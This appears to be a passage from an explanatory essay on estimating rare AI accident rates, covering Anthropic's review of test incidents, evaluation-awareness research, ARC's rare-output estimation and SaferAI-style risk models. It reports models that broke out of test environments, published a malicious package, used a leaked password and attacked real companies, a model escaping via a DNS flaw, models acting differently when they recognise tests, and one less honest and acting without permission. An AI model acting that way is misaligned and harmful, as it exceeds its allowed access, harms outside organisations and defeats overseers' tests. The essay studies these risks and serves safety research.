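In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had attacked real organisations during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice computer and find hidden text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but somebody had set up the test environment wrongly and it was connected.

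*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

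These incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. That review missed a set of runs that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, found no others as serious, so the four incidents amount to about one in 120 million records.

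The most useful rate for a developer would cover only runs in which the internet was open and the exercise was very hard or impossible to solve as intended. Anthropic didn't publish the number of such runs. Both figures are based on broader counts. In most of the 481 million records, the model had no reason to attack anyone, and many of the 141,006 runs may have had an easy solution inside the exercise.

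Anthropic then simulated these situations and an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The results differed greatly between scenarios.

| Simulated scenario | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm during a capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out of the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
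| Attack on Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic warns that the 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the AI that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in use. The table is still good evidence that Mythos 5 was more reckless than the two later models, although its last row alone shows no difference between them.

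Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that could not be solved within its limits. A set of test scenarios can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a fault tree.

The tests also failed to show that one version of Mythos 5 was worse than another. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

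### How much test recognition distorts the rates

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

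But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs testing its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

The possible error depends on which of these figures applies. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 27% of tests, the measured rate will be 7.3%, fairly close to the true 10%. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a hundredth of the true rate.

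Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in a different style during tests. By altering its internal activity, they could make it behave during a test as it would in use. This shows that a model can behave differently in tests and in use, but the researchers had trained this one to do so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the finding that models can recognise tests, using 37 openly available models from seven families. However, recognition distorts a measured failure rate only if the model's behaviour changes with it.

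*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model may also recognize a test and act on that without mentioning it, so anyone who reads only its output would miss the effect.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some models comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for, and links compliance to the belief that the test measures its capabilities. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by raising every measured failure rate by the same amount.

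In the 2026 incidents, which seem to be an example of this, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic's experiments suggest that this belief mattered less than it appears. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only a plain statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

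Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, and more evidence of this barely changed how often it continued to engage with the company's system (69% of the time before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a test that made the target look real but left permission unclear would have given about the same rate as one that made the target look fake.

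These replays began partway through a task, so the models may have been continuing what they had already started. In the full simulations, Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only in runs where it had correctly written that its surroundings were fake. If it can reliably tell real systems from simulations, its 33% rate would overestimate how often it causes severe harm on real ones. If it can mistake a real system for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did, the rate there could be just as high.

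## Predicting AI accidents from internal structure and causal steps

A clear-box prediction for an AI model could start from the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or from the chain of events that would have to happen before anyone came to harm. Researchers have tried both, but estimates from weights have worked only for small networks doing simple things. Models of the chain of events already produce figures, but experts have to supply many of the inputs.

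### What would replace a part's failure rate

An analyst could measure how often certain events occur inside a network or in its output, since weights do not wear out or break and so have no failures to count. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, which works on this problem, gives a simple example. A second program checks a model's outputs and labels one catastrophic only if three separate conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so if the three are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one catastrophe by testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to estimate roughly how often each condition holds.

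This is the same multiplication as for the two standby pumps, and it has the same weakness. Suppose one input in a billion contains something that triggers all three conditions. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the product. But the shared trigger accounts for only one in a thousand of the cases where each condition holds, so measuring the conditions separately would almost certainly miss it.

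The example therefore depends on knowing the network's structure well enough to justify assuming independence. ARC does not expect people to gain that understanding by reading the network, because it thinks a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It wants one algorithm to find the explanation and another to calculate probabilities from it.

### Rare outputs in small models

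In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) turned the problem into a task that researchers could grade. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest score. They chose tokens that the model almost never outputs, and asked how often it would output each one on random text from a specified source, such as fragments of Python code ending in a colon.

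They first estimated the tokens' true probabilities by running three small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times, so the estimates for the rarest tokens are rough. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs, too few to see most of the tokens even once.

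Two of the methods used importance sampling, which driving simulators also use to make rare traffic situations common. They calculated how changing each input token would affect the target output's score, used this to find inputs that produced that output, and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding any such input. Its main version records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each input, just before the model turns them into scores. The method splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target gets the highest score only when both parts have extreme values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 runs. The real records would contain six or seven examples of each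 extreme value, but probably none with both. The artificial records would contain about 43 with both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. That estimate is correct if the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. A cruder method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It did barely better than giving every token the same probability.

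The ranking of the methods depends on how one scores their estimates. Many were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle, so they adjusted each method's output using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They devised a score that handles zeros and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a danger than to overestimate it.

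Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting, the method that found crashes for OpenPilot, to a model's activations instead of its inputs. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tends to estimate too high, which they attribute to its assumption of independence. An auditor might welcome overestimates but could not count on them in a larger model, since assuming independence made the calculated risk too low for pumps and voting programs. Parulekar and Liu's method avoids the assumption but relies on a fitted distribution of activations, which may also be wrong for extreme values.

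These experiments bear little resemblance to accidents. The models had at most four layers, the input tokens were drawn independently at random apart from a few fixed words, and the "failure" was a single output token, which a developer could easily block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long stretches of text or actions in the world. They remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though importance sampling did better, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives one particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

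### Estimates without running the network

ARC's clearest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. They calculated the networks' average output over random inputs from the weights, without running any inputs through them.

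The method starts from the inputs, whose distribution is known exactly. It uses this distribution and the first layer's weights to calculate the average and spread of each number, or activation, in the next layer and how the activations vary together. It then repeats this layer by layer. These quantities fully describe a bell curve, but a network's activations don't follow bell curves exactly, so more detailed versions of the method also track statistics called higher-order cumulants, which capture the difference.

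For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the best versions of the method to reach the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In theory, widening the network would restore the advantage, but how well the method works on very deep networks is an open question.

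Wu and colleagues also tested the new method on rare events, by estimating how often a number in the final hidden layer would pass a high threshold. With the computation needed for about 5,700 ordinary runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to roughly 1 in 50 million. These are clear-box predictions of a rare event, and the researchers checked them by running the networks about 17 billion times.

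The method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the training that makes a network useful breaks that assumption. Wu and colleagues trained a very small network to copy another, using the method's estimates in place of samples. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suspect that the estimates got worse as the weights became less random.

### How far this is from a real model

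ARC conjectures that for any quantity people can estimate by running a network, some method that reasons from the network's structure will estimate it at least as well. If so, someone could estimate one chess program's win rate against another without having them play. Even if the conjecture is true, it may not help much, because people also have to be able to find the explanation the method relies on.

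*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal account, describes a plan to watch a model being trained, note each piece of structure as it forms, and use those notes to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Watching the training may be essential, because most cryptographers believe that a program's code can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from it beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be hopeless.

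Paul Christiano gives a simpler test in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems by generating some and counting its correct answers, but they can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. If they can't predict a common success from the model's internals, they certainly can't predict a rare failure. Christiano, who has just returned to lead ARC, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete at about 10%.

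Other work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has more modest aims. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI trained models to be easier to read and found small circuits that could perform some simple behaviours. It described "a long path" from there to its most powerful models. The review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that current methods for dividing a network into meaningful parts lack solid theoretical foundations. This difficulty is more basic, because building a fault tree requires a list of parts before their failure rates can be estimated.

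Interpretability can still provide evidence about risk, but mostly by revealing dangers rather than ruling them out. If researchers find a mechanism that makes a model lie to its users, they have shown that the danger exists, whatever the behavioural tests found. How much they learn from finding no such mechanism depends on how much of the network they have explained. Even an explanation that covers 99% of what a model does could completely miss a failure that happens once in a million uses.

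*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that ARC's plan may also explain the wrong part of a model. A search for explanations has to choose what to explain, and the obvious choice is whatever makes the model perform well. A tendency to scheme (to behave well until misbehaving would benefit the model) might contribute nothing to performance. The search would then have no more reason to explain scheming than to explain countless other details that don't affect performance. ARC later replied that it has much clearer and bolder answers in 2026, though they may not be more comforting.

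### Splitting an accident into steps

An analyst can build a fault tree of the events around an AI model without examining the model's internals. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, explain how this might work. The analyst first builds scenarios, each of which runs from a source of danger through intermediate events to a specific harm, and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is.

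One event tree begins when a developer releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. It then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Its possible outcomes include a minor disruption and a widespread power failure.

Touzet and colleagues complain that most published AI risk work stops after the first step, in which developers measure what a model can do and report the score. A score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would use the ability, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. In other work, researchers describe detailed scenarios without estimating anything. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with estimates, because the analyst needs the scenario to know which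 probabilities to estimate and how they depend on each other.

Touzet and colleagues accept that the data are poor, because new abilities have little history and nobody can reproduce real conditions closely enough in a laboratory. They suggest asking experts, ideally with a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which the experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The analyst then uses Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times to see how the results spread out. They describe this as a way to compensate for scarce data, which seems too generous, because the simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the calculation correctly but adds no evidence about whether the experts are right.

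### A model of cyber misuse

SaferAI applied this approach to criminals who use AI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The steps in the model come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use. The analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then how AI would change each factor. SaferAI also published a general guide, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

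The study links the AI model to the factors through the model's results on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts and language models estimate what a given level of performance on those tasks would mean for an attacker, and the study compares the increases in risk that the two groups predict. The estimates then go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability that depends on the quantities feeding into it.

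A simplified version with invented figures shows how such a model behaves.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Where the figure might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 | Incident records, then judgment |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 15% | Incident records, then judgment from test scores |
| Chance of gaining wider control | 30% | 30% | Incident records |
| Chance of doing damage before detection | 20% | 24% | Judgment |
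| Average loss | $2 million | $2 million | Insurance claims |
| Expected loss per year | $12 million | $32.4 million | Calculation |

Three fairly small changes multiply to raise the expected loss 2.7-fold. The test scores are measured, and the figures for attacks without AI can in principle be measured too. But experts use their judgment to convert the number of hacking tasks an AI solves into a 15% chance of breaking in, and the whole predicted increase comes from judgments like this.

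Suppose the experts are 90% confident that their estimate of each of the five factors is at most three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 12, giving a range of roughly $3 million to $380 million a year. If the errors all go the same way, perhaps because the same experts give too much weight to the same test scores, the total could be wrong by a factor of 243, giving a range of about $130,000 to nearly $8 billion. The central estimate is $32.4 million in both cases, but the width of the range depends more on whether the errors are shared than on any individual figure.

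The steps can also depend on each other. For example, one attacker in ten might be skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step would then be 17%, and multiplying the two rates would give a 2.9% chance of passing both. The true chance would be 7.3%, because nearly half of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled, compared with one in ten at the start. A Bayesian network can account for this by including skill as a variable that affects both steps, but someone still has to estimate how common skill is and how much it helps. AI might change how much skill helps by making unskilled attackers succeed more often.

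Using language models as estimators makes it easy to update all these judgments when a new AI model comes out. But agreement between human and AI estimators is weak evidence that they are right, because the AI estimators were trained on human writing and language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

### What goes into a safety case

Developers deciding whether to train or release a model increasingly rely on a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses for its software. Touzet and colleagues distinguish safety cases, which are meant to show that one system is safe enough, usually by addressing particular dangers in turn, from risk models, which are meant to list every scenario and estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to use risk models to identify which dangers matter most, then use safety cases to justify the protections against them.

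According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and arranges its protections in layers, which include sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems), monitoring and the model's own alignment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment.

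The test at each stage is whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", which is a qualitative judgment. An earlier post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a similar judgment, in which an internal group assessed the remaining risk and advised OpenAI's leaders on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. A safety case could include a probability, but it doesn't have to.

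Like any backups, these layers may fail together. A model clever enough to defeat the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor, so multiplying the two failure rates could greatly underestimate the chance of an undetected escape. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. These attempts could provide evidence about whether the layers fail together, if someone also checks what the monitors detected each time.

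A calculation of the chance of escape can also leave out a route. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), a research model got limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Until someone found the flaw, any model that thought of that route could have used it, so the chance of escape was not a small random risk on each attempt.

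Developers can make some decisions without an accident rate. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. This comparison was enough to reject it, just as engineers can use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to compare two designs even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. But it could not show that the older model, which was already in use, was safe. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's proposals for safety cases but did not know whether they would be enough.

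Touzet and colleagues found that all five of the other industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine calculated probabilities with firm rules that certain things must never happen, such as aviation's rule against single failures. AI developers can impose such rules on the systems around a model, for example by cutting the model's internet connection. They can't yet prove much about the model itself, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI whose safety people can verify.

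### Whether the numbers help

Critics can dispute specific parts of an explicit model. Someone who thinks that, with AI, the chance of getting in would rise to 12% rather than 15% can change that figure and see the expected loss fall by a fifth. Nobody can do this with a statement that the risk is "moderate". Touzet and colleagues add that numbers make it possible to see which step AI affects most, and therefore where a safeguard would do most good, and to say how uncertain each estimate is. A developer can also see which tests are missing by looking for steps in the model that have no evidence behind them.

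People may remember the $32.4 million and forget the range. Touzet and colleagues warn of this, and say that quantitative estimates are not necessarily more accurate than other kinds. They also note that standard statistics can fail against an opponent who learns. If 100 phishing attempts fail, a simple model treats the next one as another draw from the same distribution, even though the attackers have learned from every failure.

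False precision would do most harm if regulators used the total to pass or fail developers. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Suppose the limit for the invented example was $50 million a year. The central estimate would pass, but even if the errors were independent, there would be almost a 40% chance that the true figure was over the limit. A developer could pass by adjusting two or three judgments slightly in its own favour, and an auditor might find each one reasonable. Comparing the upper end of the range with the limit would be safer, but it would give developers a reason to claim more certainty than they have.

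This problem is less serious when the model's predictions can be checked against events. Cyberattacks are common, so if the model predicts that successful attacks will rise from 6 a year to 16, investigators should be able to tell within a few years whether they did, although better defences and unreported attacks would make the answer less certain. A model of how an AI system might escape human control could use the same diagrams and software, but it would have no baseline rate to start from, and the experts would get almost no feedback on their estimates unless the accident happened.
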